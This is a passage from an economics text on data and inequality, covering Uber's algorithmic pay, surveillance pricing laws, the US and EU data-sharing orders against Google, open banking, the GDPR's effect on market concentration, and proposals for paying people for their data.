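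Vallarino (2025), in *Data for Inclusion*, simulated the effect of Score+, a credit score that also counts good behavior, such as paying on time, in Uruguay, where lenders had relied mainly on records of missed payments. In the simulation, people in the third to sixth tenths of the income ranking gained most. The poorest two tenths gained almost nothing, probably because they had too little contact with banks to leave a record.

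Interest costs as a share of income fell by 15 to 25 percent for households in the second to fifth income tenths. But Vallarino assigned a lower interest rate to households that met the criteria, so the fall partly reflects that assumption. The pattern across income groups is more informative. New records help people who already have bank accounts, phones or regular bills, and the very poorest may have few of these.

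### Pay that changes with each trip

Ride-hailing platforms used to calculate pay in a way drivers could check. When Uber started in Britain, passengers paid by distance and time, and Uber kept 20 percent of the fare, later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced *dynamic pricing* in London, and then in the rest of the country. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. Drivers do not see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

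The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms use detailed data on workers and local demand to pay people different hourly rates for much the same work, under formulas that keep changing. Drivers she interviewed compared the job to gambling. She thinks giving workers access to the data would not be enough and that the law should ban the practice.

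In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that requests drivers' data from companies on the drivers' behalf. Data protection law gives people the right to ask a company for the data it holds about them.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
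|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, are adjusted for inflation, and leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 percent if waiting counts as work, as a British court ruled it does, but by 3 percent if it does not. Most of the loss therefore came from drivers waiting longer for passengers. Uber does not pay for that time, so extra drivers on the road cost it little.

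Press reports had put Uber's cut as high as 47 percent on some trips. An Uber spokesman replied that this was not the case over a whole week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. The average cut in the study did stay at 25 percent, but Uber now takes a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips. If it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. Under the old rule it would have kept 25 percent, or £12.50.

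This helps explain why Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier period, 2020 to early 2022, covers much of the pandemic, so it is an unusual starting point.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year on each side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before and did not differ clearly in hours or experience, but those who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered. If Uber mainly used its data to pay less to people who accept anything, one would expect those who accepted more trips to do worse. The study does not test directly whether Uber sets pay from a driver's own history, which is the most serious part of Dubal's charge.

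Drivers' experience also became less useful for a time. The researchers trained a program to predict pay from more than 60 features of a trip, such as its distance and the time of day. When they trained it on trips from 2022, its predictions for 2023 were less accurate than always guessing the average. A version trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers could probably relearn the pattern too, as long as Uber did not change it again.

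The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in Britain. They had also volunteered through a campaigning organization, so they may have been less content than most. Traffic, demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time as the pricing, and Binns and colleagues do not claim the new pricing caused the fall in pay.

### When a personal price helps or hurts

In *personalized pricing*, a seller uses data about a customer to estimate how much she would pay and sets her price accordingly. Critics call it *surveillance pricing*. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, mentions browsing history and physical location among the data that companies collect.

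Whether setting prices from personal data helps a poorer customer depends on why she would pay more or less than others. Suppose a stroller costs a shop $40. A well-off parent would pay up to $100 for it, and a poorer one up to $60. If the shop has to set one price, it makes more profit by selling one stroller at $100 than two at $60.

A shop sells diapers that cost it $10 a box. Three parents with cars will pay up to $15, because they can drive to a cheaper store. A poorer parent without a car will pay up to $24. If the shop charges everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $15.

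| | Stroller | Diapers |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer parent, one price for all | Goes without | Pays $15 |
| Poorer parent, personal price | Pays $60 | Pays $24 |
| Shop's profit, one price for all | $60 | $20 |
| Shop's profit, personal prices | $80 | $29 |

Prices set from personal data help poorer customers when a low income makes them refuse high prices, but harm them when a low income leaves them with nowhere else to shop. The shop's profit rises in both cases. Groceries may often be an example of the harmful case, since people cannot put off buying food and not everyone can reach a second store.

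In January 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from an inquiry into companies that sell pricing tools and advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Its staff found that these companies could help sellers adjust prices using a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online cart. The companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers. The FTC's examples were hypothetical. In one, a website identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings do not show how many shoppers paid more or whether those shoppers were poor.

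Several U.S. states have acted without waiting for that evidence. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. New Jersey went further in July 2026 by banning such pricing for groceries. According to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), the law covers data collected online and through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores. It also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. These labels let a store change prices within seconds.

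New York's legislature sent the governor a ban on surveillance pricing that would make the state the third to have one, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Law360 also reports that the New York City Council has approved its own ban, the second by a U.S. city. In California, a lawmaker was still trying to pass a similar bill near the end of the legislative session, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*.

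A complete ban would protect the parent buying diapers but also stop the shop from offering the stroller for $60. A law could avoid this by allowing personal discounts, but a shop could then raise its list price and discount it for everyone except the customers it expects to pay in full.

### Missing from the data, or sorted by it

In her report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, Diebold argues that being missing from data is a form of exclusion, which she calls the "data divide." For example, Americans with low incomes own fewer fitness trackers, so they are less likely to get an early warning of health problems. Most participants in genetic studies are of European descent, so treatments based on those studies may work less well for everyone else.

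Diebold's own examples show that poorer people are not always missing from the data. In Chicago, a network of sensors that measure pollution and other conditions mostly covered the richest and poorest areas. In Washington, D.C., microphones that alert the police to gunshots covered about a quarter of the city, mostly low-income neighborhoods. So a neighborhood can appear often in police data while its residents have little credit history.

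The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy see the danger in the scoring itself. They point out that lenders used to turn many people away but now lend to more of them, cheaply to those who score well and expensively to those who don't. Max Weber defined a person's class partly by what they could obtain in markets. Fourcade and Healy argue that scores now partly determine this, and they call a person's place in such a ranking a *classification situation*. People with similar scores face similar prices and chances, even if they never meet. A low score also looks deserved, because it seems to reflect only the person's own conduct.

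Adding Dana's rent payments to her file would solve the problem Diebold describes, because lenders would see how reliable she is. It would not help a neighbor whose hours change every week and who really does have an 8 percent chance of defaulting. Even with a perfectly accurate score, lenders would charge the neighbor more interest, leaving her less to save.

A credit score is also partly a result of class. Someone who loses a badly paid job may miss a payment and then pay more for credit, so lasting differences between people with high and low scores could come from their jobs rather than their scores. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow people like Rosa and Dana, who have the same income and work history but different scores, and see whether their wealth diverged.

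## Laws that make firms share data

A year of bank statements might have persuaded the lender that Dana was as reliable as Rosa, but Dana's bank holds the statements. *Data portability* is a person's right to have her own data moved from one firm to another, so she chooses what moves and who gets it. A *data-sharing mandate* is a law or court order that makes a firm give rivals or customers access to data it holds. When rivals get the access, the data usually covers the firm's customers in general, whether or not they asked for it to be shared. Google is now under two such mandates, one from a US court and one from the European Commission.

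The case for sharing starts from the fact that data is nonrival. If Google gives a small search engine a copy of its click records, the only direct cost is preparing and sending the copy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Data Boom Is Here* argues that start-ups, which once struggled to raise capital, now struggle to get data. It cites research showing that around 2000 most successful Silicon Valley start-ups went public, while by the 2010s most sold themselves to established companies. Sharing may also matter to workers, since in Groh's model a dominant data seller can hold wages down by not selling to some firms.

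Forced sharing can also reduce the amount of data collected. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on weather sensors and earns $15 million from the readings. If a law gives its rivals the readings and competition cuts its earnings to $8 million, the company will stop paying for sensors, and nobody will have the readings. A search engine, by contrast, collects clicks as a by-product of answering queries, so it would go on recording them even if ten rivals received copies.

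Google's parent company, Alphabet, argues that rivals could use shared data to copy the output of its algorithms, since a record of what users saw shows what Google ranked first. Mandates can partly address this by limiting what rivals may do with the data.

Privacy is harder to protect, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed from the data. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs in which a number replaced each user's name. The number still linked all of one person's searches, and one woman's searches about a surname, a local landscaper and a named housing development were enough to identify her.

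### The American order against Google

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. On September 2, 2025 he ordered Google to share data but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. Google may also keep paying to be the default search engine, but each agreement can last no more than a year.

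The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated December 5, sets out what approved rivals can get:

- **Index data.** For every web page in Google's search index, rivals get the address, the times Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a few other labels.
- **User data.** Rivals get the records of searches and clicks that Google uses to build two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. They don't get the systems themselves.
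- **Search results.** For up to five years, a rival can send some of its users' queries to Google and show the results Google returns. In the first year, these can make up at most 40 percent of the rival's U.S. queries, and the limit then falls.

A rival can choose which queries to send, so it would presumably send the rare ones it answers badly. But 40 percent may still be too low for a very small search engine. At Cliqz, the German search engine in Klein and colleagues' experiment, the two groups of queries that had too little data made up 74 percent of searches.

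To become a "Qualified Competitor", a company must offer or plan to offer a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product in the United States. It must also meet security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security. It has to qualify again every year. A committee of five experts advises the government on these decisions.

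The user data may be old by the time a rival can use it. The judgment requires Google to provide it at least twice, and the court will decide whether to require more releases. Two releases in six years would help with queries whose best answers rarely change, such as how to unblock a sink, but hardly at all with news or prices. The government must also settle the privacy safeguards before Google shares any data, and Google then has up to six months to build them.

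Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on January 16, 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing (Berg, 2026, *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*). It wants the appeals court to overturn both the monopoly finding and the remedies. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, and by July they were asking for harsher remedies (MLex, 2026, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*). The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

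One legal question is whether ordering Google to share data fits the offense. The judge found that Google broke the law through its distribution agreements, not by refusing to share data. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) argues that there is no evidence that forced sharing would cure any specific violation, and that the order wrongly reaches AI products, which the trial did not cover. The judge reasoned that the agreements brought Google searches it would otherwise have had to compete for, so its data is partly a gain from breaking the law.

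Meanwhile the two sides are still arguing about how the order will work. In May 2026 they disagreed over whether Google's outside lawyers could see applicants' plans to compete with Google, according to a court filing by the US Department of Justice (2026). A small company might hesitate to apply if it thought Google's side could see its plans. Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* that Google told the court in the fall that the government's proposed measures went beyond the original order.

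### Search data in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, places duties on very large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. These duties apply to Google without proof that it has broken the law. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to anonymize the users' personal data.

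Google began offering a data set in March 2024. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the full set cost €1.6 million to €9.9 million per quarter, depending on the buyer's revenue, and the data was four and a half months old on average. Only one company took a license, and it bought a small sample.

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified what Google must do to comply. The decision carries no fine because it does not judge whether Google had complied before. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says that search engines and AI chatbots with a search function can apply for the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor must approve each company before it receives any data, and again every year.

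The American and European orders differ in ways that matter to a small rival:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How fresh the user data is | At least two releases | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Price | Marginal cost | Added cost plus a limited return on capital |
| Use in AI | May use it to serve users of a generative AI product | May improve a chatbot's search, but not train a general-purpose model |
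| Copies of Google's results | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| How long it lasts | Six years | Up to five years per company, while Google remains a gatekeeper |

*Truth on the Market*, a blog critical of the EU's approach, prefers the American version, which it considers narrower and more closely tied to proven harm (Truth on the Market's *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy*). But that narrowness also means the American data will be out of date for much of the six years.

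The European price rule accounts for the incentive problem. Google can normally charge only the extra cost of sharing, but it can add a margin if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it. Google is unlikely to be able to show this because it handles about 90 percent of European searches.

Google had until November 2026 to finish the data set and has until January 2027 to set the price, so rivals could start receiving data early in 2027. Google has appealed, saying the decision would force it to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The search engine DuckDuckGo complains that recipients must pass outside audits, while nobody outside Google has to audit the cost and filtering figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces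 no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission may audit Google's costs but doesn't have to.

### Why rare queries are hard to anonymize

The rare queries that a small search engine most needs are also the riskiest to share, since fewer people could have typed them. Strict anonymization therefore tends to remove the most useful data.

Google's original method kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) calculates that this left out more than 99 percent of distinct queries and 42 percent of all searches. The second figure is lower because popular queries are repeated often. If 60 people search for "weather" and 40 others each type something unique, removing the unique queries deletes 40 of the 41 distinct queries but 40 of the 100 searches.

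The Commission's method checks the parts of a query separately. Ted, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design the steps, explains them in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*.

1. Google removes account names, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches.
2. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and single words. If about 50 people or fewer have searched for any one of them, Google deletes the query.
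3. Google deletes the longest 5 percent of queries in each language, since these are more likely to contain text someone pasted by accident.
4. Google replaces the user's location with a region. If fewer than 1,000 users share the same region, language and type of device, it gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the query.
5. Google links up to three queries in a row when the user was plainly refining the same search.

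Suppose three people have searched for "wheelchair ramp hire Dundrum". Google's old method would delete the query because only three people typed it. The Commission's method would probably keep it, because each of the four words is common in other searches. Both methods would delete a parcel tracking number. The Commission estimates that its method, which checks the parts of a query separately, removes 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries, while the old method removes 90 to 100 percent.

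The new data is still less useful than what Google has. Rivals don't get users' search histories, which Schaefer and Sapi found make each click more informative. Alphabet offered to replace each rare query with a similar, more common one, but that can change the meaning. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which a driver could just as easily have typed.

The method's safety is still in dispute. Google said its security staff took less than two hours to link searches to named people under the Commission's draft. The Commission replied that 10 to 15 Google engineers had spent at least two months on the tests, and that Google had picked out the worst cases instead of showing that an attacker could identify many people or a chosen person. But it tightened the rules after Google's criticism, raising the minimum group from 50 to 1,000.

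Google also found an error in the Commission's tests. When the Commission's experts tried to link very similar queries by the same person in groups of 5,000, they succeeded about half the time, not 20 percent as their report had said. They did little better than chance with unrelated queries. The second result matters more, because a profile like the one in the AOL logs comes from linking unrelated queries.

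Some of the critics had a stake in the outcome. Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several people or groups who responded to the Commission's consultation. But Brave, which runs a rival search engine and could have applied for the data, also said the draft did not protect users, according to TechRadar. Brave sells search results to other companies, so it might have lost customers if Google's data were cheap.

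Anonymization covers only the person who typed the query. If Alice searches for Bob, a rival may receive Bob's name if enough other people have searched for it. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, pointed out in a letter to the Commission that privacy law still protects Bob, so the rival must handle his data lawfully. However, Bob is unlikely to know that the rival has his data.

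### Open banking

With portability, customers know who is getting their data. The best-studied example is *open banking*, in which a bank must send a customer's records to another company at the customer's request. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build such a system, which opened in 2018. European Union law introduced similar rights at about the same time.

A transfer works like this:

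1. A customer applies for a loan online and agrees to share, say, a year of transactions.
2. The lender's website sends her to her own bank, where she logs in. The lender never sees her password.
3. The bank gives the lender a digital key that opens only the records she chose. She can cancel it later.
4. The lender's software uses the key to collect the records.

Before open banking, many apps asked customers for their bank passwords and copied whatever appeared on the screen.

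*Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies. Venture capital investment in a country's financial technology start-ups rose by roughly half after it adopted such a policy. Countries where people already trusted these start-ups were more likely to adopt one, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The paper's British data show that small businesses formed new borrowing relationships with financial technology lenders, and that consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit.

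Their model suggests that everyone gains when companies use the data to give advice, but that some borrowers pay more when lenders use it to set interest rates. The right to keep records private is also worth less once most reliable borrowers give it up. Suppose that 6 of 100 applicants will default, and that 60 applicants share their bank records, only one of whom will default. Of the 40 who refuse, 5 will default, so a lender would see a 12.5 percent risk in each of them, including a careful borrower who dislikes being watched.

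The evidence on disadvantaged borrowers is fairly encouraging. Nam (2022), in *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, studied loan applications to a large German online lender. Riskier borrowers were more willing to share their bank data, and sharing raised the chance of approval and lowered interest rates. Approval rose most for people with low credit scores, while interest rates fell most for people with high scores. People who chose to share may have differed from those who didn't in ways the data did not capture, and a low credit score is not the same as a low income. Still, we would expect this pattern if bank records helped people like Dana.

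### Portability in the United States, the EU and Britain

In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau waited until October 2024 to issue a rule that would have made banks send the records, free of charge, to companies the customer chose. Banking groups sued immediately. After the change of government in 2025, the bureau asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it instead. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it.

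Americans can still share their bank data, but companies negotiate the terms among themselves. In September 2025 Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, agreed to pay JPMorgan Chase, the largest U.S. bank, for access to its customers' data. If such fees spread, free budgeting apps may start charging their users or shut down.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends portability to connected products such as cars, tractors and factory machines. A farmer can have her tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop, not just the manufacturer's dealer. The shop may not use the data to build a competing tractor. Companies that are gatekeepers under the DMA may not receive data this way, which keeps the law from adding to the largest data collections.

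The Data Act also makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A provider can require at most two months' notice, and it normally has 30 days to complete the move. Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge customers no more than the move costs them, and after that they may not charge for it at all.

Even a modest fee can keep a small customer from switching providers. Suppose a bakery chain spends $20,000 a year on cloud services and would have to pay $9,000 to move its data out. A provider that is 10 percent cheaper would save it $2,000 a year, so the move would take four and a half years to pay for itself. Without the fee, the chain would save money from the first year, though it may still have to rewrite software that works only with its old provider.

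In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, which would copy open banking in other industries, such as energy and telecoms. An energy customer could then let a comparison service read her actual usage and find her the cheapest tariff. Each industry needs its own regulations before anyone can use such a scheme.

### When privacy law favors large firms

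Data-sharing laws are meant to spread data, but privacy laws restrict its movement, which can help the firms that already have the most. A company that collects data from millions of its own users can keep using it internally, while a small one often has to get data from others. Legal advice costs both about the same, so it takes up a larger share of the small company's budget. People may also be more willing to give consent to a company they know.

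The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for things like advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these companies for EU visitors. They tended to keep the largest, and an index of concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained market share.

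In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that nearly all technology providers lost business under the GDPR. Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew. Websites that the law did not cover also cut back on these providers, perhaps because they used the same software or wanted to be safe.

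The usual reply is that these effects were temporary. In Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's data, the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though they lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Their index also measures how many websites use each company, not its revenue. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) reports another offsetting effect at a company that serves online travel sites. The company observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers, but it could track the remaining ones for longer, and advertisers valued them more.

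Other studies suggest that the costs reached well beyond advertising. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. After the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing. The researchers estimate that the law acted like a 20 percent increase in the cost of data. For a firm that spends 2 percent of its budget on data, that would raise total costs by at most 0.4 percent, which few customers would notice. Some of the deleted data may also have been data that firms had little use for or should never have collected.

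New products may have suffered more. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of the apps that developers never launched would probably have become popular.

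Privacy law does not have to favor large firms. Rules that apply only to the largest companies avoid the problem of fixed legal costs for small ones. The DMA, for example, bars only gatekeepers from combining a user's personal data across their services without consent. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta, which owns Facebook, €200 million for breaking this rule.

### From firms to households

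Researchers have mostly studied what these laws do to firms. Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing search data changes household incomes, and such sharing has barely begun in the EU. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) supports data sharing as a first step but expects it to do little for competition on its own, because Google would still be the default search engine on most devices. That expectation is consistent with Allcott and colleagues' simulation for the United States.

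Even if sharing data helped rivals compete, it might not move money from rich households to poorer ones. If Microsoft's Bing took a tenth of Google's searches, profit would pass from Alphabet's shareholders to Microsoft's. Broad index funds own both companies, so many of these shareholders would be the same households. Poorer families would gain only if competition made search better, or if it made advertising cheaper and the shops that advertise then cut their prices.

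Open banking is more likely to help families directly, because a borrower who gets a cheaper loan keeps the savings. But it does nothing for people without a bank account. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, about 4 percent of U.S. households, and about a fifth of those with incomes below $15,000, had no bank account in 2023.

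## Owning personal data and being paid for it

People earn nothing from the right to move their data from one firm to another. Some economists would go further and give people ownership of the data firms collect about them, so they could sell it to as many buyers as they liked. Others want firms to pay for data as they pay for work, or governments to tax data and share out the revenue. Each proposal would give some of the income from data to people who own no shares.

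### Why firms hold back their data

Jones and Tonetti built a model to compare different owners of data. Each firm makes one product, and each unit it sells generates one unit of data. A firm's workers produce more when it has more data, whether the data comes from its own customers or another firm's. Their example is self-driving cars. If a Tesla records a drive through a snowstorm, Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, could train its software on the same data.

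Tesla could sell the record, but a rival that learned from it would be more likely to displace the company. In the numerical version of the model, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20 percent yearly risk of losing its market and would last five years on average. The risk is proportional to the square of the share sold, so a firm that sells half its data faces a 5 percent risk. Each firm sells data until the income from selling a little more no longer makes up for the added risk.

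When a newcomer displaces a firm, the firm's shareholders are ruined, but the public loses much less because the newcomer makes the same product. Firms therefore guard their data more closely than is good for everyone else. They also use all the data they have on their own customers, because the firms don't bear the loss of privacy.

Consumers who owned the data would not care whether Tesla or Waymo won, so they would sell to both until the loss of privacy outweighed the payment. This assumes that a consumer cannot commit to selling to a single firm. If she could, Tesla might buy exclusive rights, and the data would be as concentrated as before.

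### How much sharing is best

In the model, the best share of a person's data for other firms to use is

√(η / ((1 − η) × κ))

where

- η (eta) is how much data matters in production. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, so 10 percent more data raises output by about 0.6 percent;
- κ (kappa) is the weight people put on privacy. They set it at 0.2, which makes having every firm use all of one's data as bad as losing 10 percent of one's consumption.

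With these values, the best share is 56 percent. Consumers would sell a little less, because firms with market power pay only three-quarters of what the data is worth to society. The figures below come from the 2019 working paper and show consumption and welfare as a percentage of the best outcome.

| Who controls the data | Share used by other firms | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 56% | 100% | 100% |
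| Consumers own it | 49% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Firms own it | 13% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell it | 0% | 49% | 40% |

A welfare figure of 92.5 percent means that firm ownership is as bad for people as the best outcome with everyone's consumption cut by 7.5 percent. Consumption falls by 10 percent, but greater privacy makes up for part of the loss. A ban on all data sales does so badly because each firm then learns only from its own customers, however large the economy becomes. The ban also slows growth from 0.79 to 0.67 percent a year. It would be far stricter than Europe's GDPR.

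The gap between consumer and firm ownership is much the same in the published article, where firms sell their competitors 25 percent as much data as consumers would, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2020). The working paper's figures give 27 percent. In slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in March 2020, however, the three shares were 66, 59 and 16 percent. The ranking is much more reliable than the exact numbers, which the two economists describe as illustrative rather than fitted to the U.S. economy.

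They also tried many other values for privacy and the risk of displacement. Consumer ownership usually did much better. Firm ownership did better only when displacement was a weak threat and people cared a great deal about privacy, and then by less than 1 percent.

### Who would gain from ownership

Jones and Tonetti's model treats all consumers as alike, so it cannot show whether poorer families would gain more or less than richer ones. It does have implications for owners and workers. Consumers would earn about 4.8 cents from their data for every dollar they spend, but firms would anticipate this and raise prices by 4.8 percent, so the payment itself would leave consumers no richer. They gain instead because firms with more data make more and better goods.

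The division of income hardly changes either. About 80 percent of output goes to production workers and about 20 percent to profits, whoever owns the data. So even if the model is right, consumer ownership would make the economy larger without moving income from shareholders to workers.

In a version with rich and poor households, spending would still create the data, so a family that spends twice as much would have twice as much to sell. Paying families for their data would be less unequal than paying the money out to shareholders, because share ownership is far more concentrated than spending, but richer families would still receive more.

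*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) allows customers to differ. It compares a ban on selling customers' data, a market in which the seller can make binding promises about that data, and a market with no limits, where nobody can trust such promises. Without further assumptions, any of the three might be best for all consumers.

Suppose a shop sells a fitness watch for $100 when selling customers' data is banned. In a data market, it might charge $105 for a watch whose records it promises to keep private and $85 for one whose records it may sell. Someone who would pay at most $90, and would mind the sale of her records no more than losing $3, can now afford a watch. A richer customer who wants privacy pays $5 more than before. Dworczak and colleagues conclude that data markets tend to benefit the poor if people with higher incomes are willing to pay more for the product.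 That is probably true of fitness watches, but it was not true of the diapers in the earlier example, for which the parent without a car would pay the most.

### How reusable data is

All the gains from wider ownership depend on one firm's data being useful to another. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a U.S. research center, doubts that it usually is. It cites a survey in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to build a competitor. They said there was not enough data to recreate Facebook, and that it was too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else.

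Its other example is the casino company Caesars. During its bankruptcy, assessors valued the customer loyalty program at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset. But an official report warned that it would be hard to sell, because another casino would have trouble fitting the records into its own program.

If most data is like this, consumers would gain little from owning it, because few firms would want it. Jones and Tonetti partly concede this. Their model assumes that every firm's data is equally useful to all the others, and they say it may suit a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy. An X-ray can train one hospital's software about as well as another's, and AI developers have bought licenses to the same archives of text. A log of who pressed which button in an app is much less useful to other firms.

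Consumers might also sell too much of their data. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (Cong, Xie and Zhang, 2021) models an economy in which firms use data for research. In the model, monopoly pricing leaves too few people working in research, and firms use data to make up for the shortage. The economy therefore overuses data, even though consumers own it and dislike losing privacy. The paper recommends subsidizing research instead of restricting data.

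### Data as labor

Companies treat the data people produce as capital that they happen to find. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that this distributes the gains unequally and gives users little reason to supply good data. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, two of its five authors, summarize the proposal to treat data as labor in *Should we treat data as labor?* In their view, someone who tags a friend in a photo, tells a voice assistant to skip a song or reviews a barbershop is doing a little unpaid work for a technology company.

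One proposed explanation for why people aren't paid for their data is *monopsony*, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. Suppose only one company buys photo captions, and each caption is worth 10 cents to it. At 4 cents, 1,000 people would write one, and the company would gain $60. At 6 cents, 1,400 people would, but the company would have to pay all of them the higher price and would gain only $56. So it pays 4 cents, and the other 400 people write nothing, even though they would accept 6 cents for a caption worth 10 cents to the company.

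Lanier and Weyl want more competition between buyers of data, and "data labor unions" that could bargain, call strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data. They also suggest that regulators consider a minimum data wage. They hope pay for data could replace some of the income people lose if AI takes their jobs.

The argument for paying people for their data is strongest where effort improves the data. AI developers already pay doctors and programmers to write examples, because careless ones are of little use. But a phone owner produces location data just by going to work, which she would do anyway, so paying her would change who gets the money without improving the data.

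### One person's data reveals another's

The main objection is that most people would get very little for their data even in a free market, because other people's data already reveals so much of it. Economists call this a *data externality*. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an example of two people. Identical twins illustrate it well because they have nearly the same DNA, so one twin's genetic data reveals most of the other's.

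A genetics company would pay up to $100 for each twin's DNA data. Ana would give up her privacy for $50, but Bea would want $300. If they were strangers, the company would buy Ana's data and leave Bea alone. As twins, they bargain from a much weaker position:

1. The company can always get Ana's data by offering her $50.
2. Ana's data reveals almost everything about Bea's, so Bea has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing.
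3. If Bea sells, her data reveals Ana's too, so Ana will also accept almost nothing.

| | Strangers | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Ana | $50 | About $0 |
| Payment to Bea | No sale | About $0 |
| Value of the data to the company | $100 | $200 |
| Ana's loss of privacy | $50 | $50 |
| Bea's loss of privacy | $0 | $300 |
| Net gain to all three | $50 | −$150 |

If Bea's privacy were worth only $80 to her, the sale would produce a net gain, since the company would gain $200 and the twins would lose $130. But the company would still pay them almost nothing. A data market can therefore be efficient and still leave the people the data describes worse off.

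Together, the twins could refuse any offer below $350, and the company would give up. This is a good argument for data unions, but a union of a million people has little power if another million very similar people sell their data on their own.

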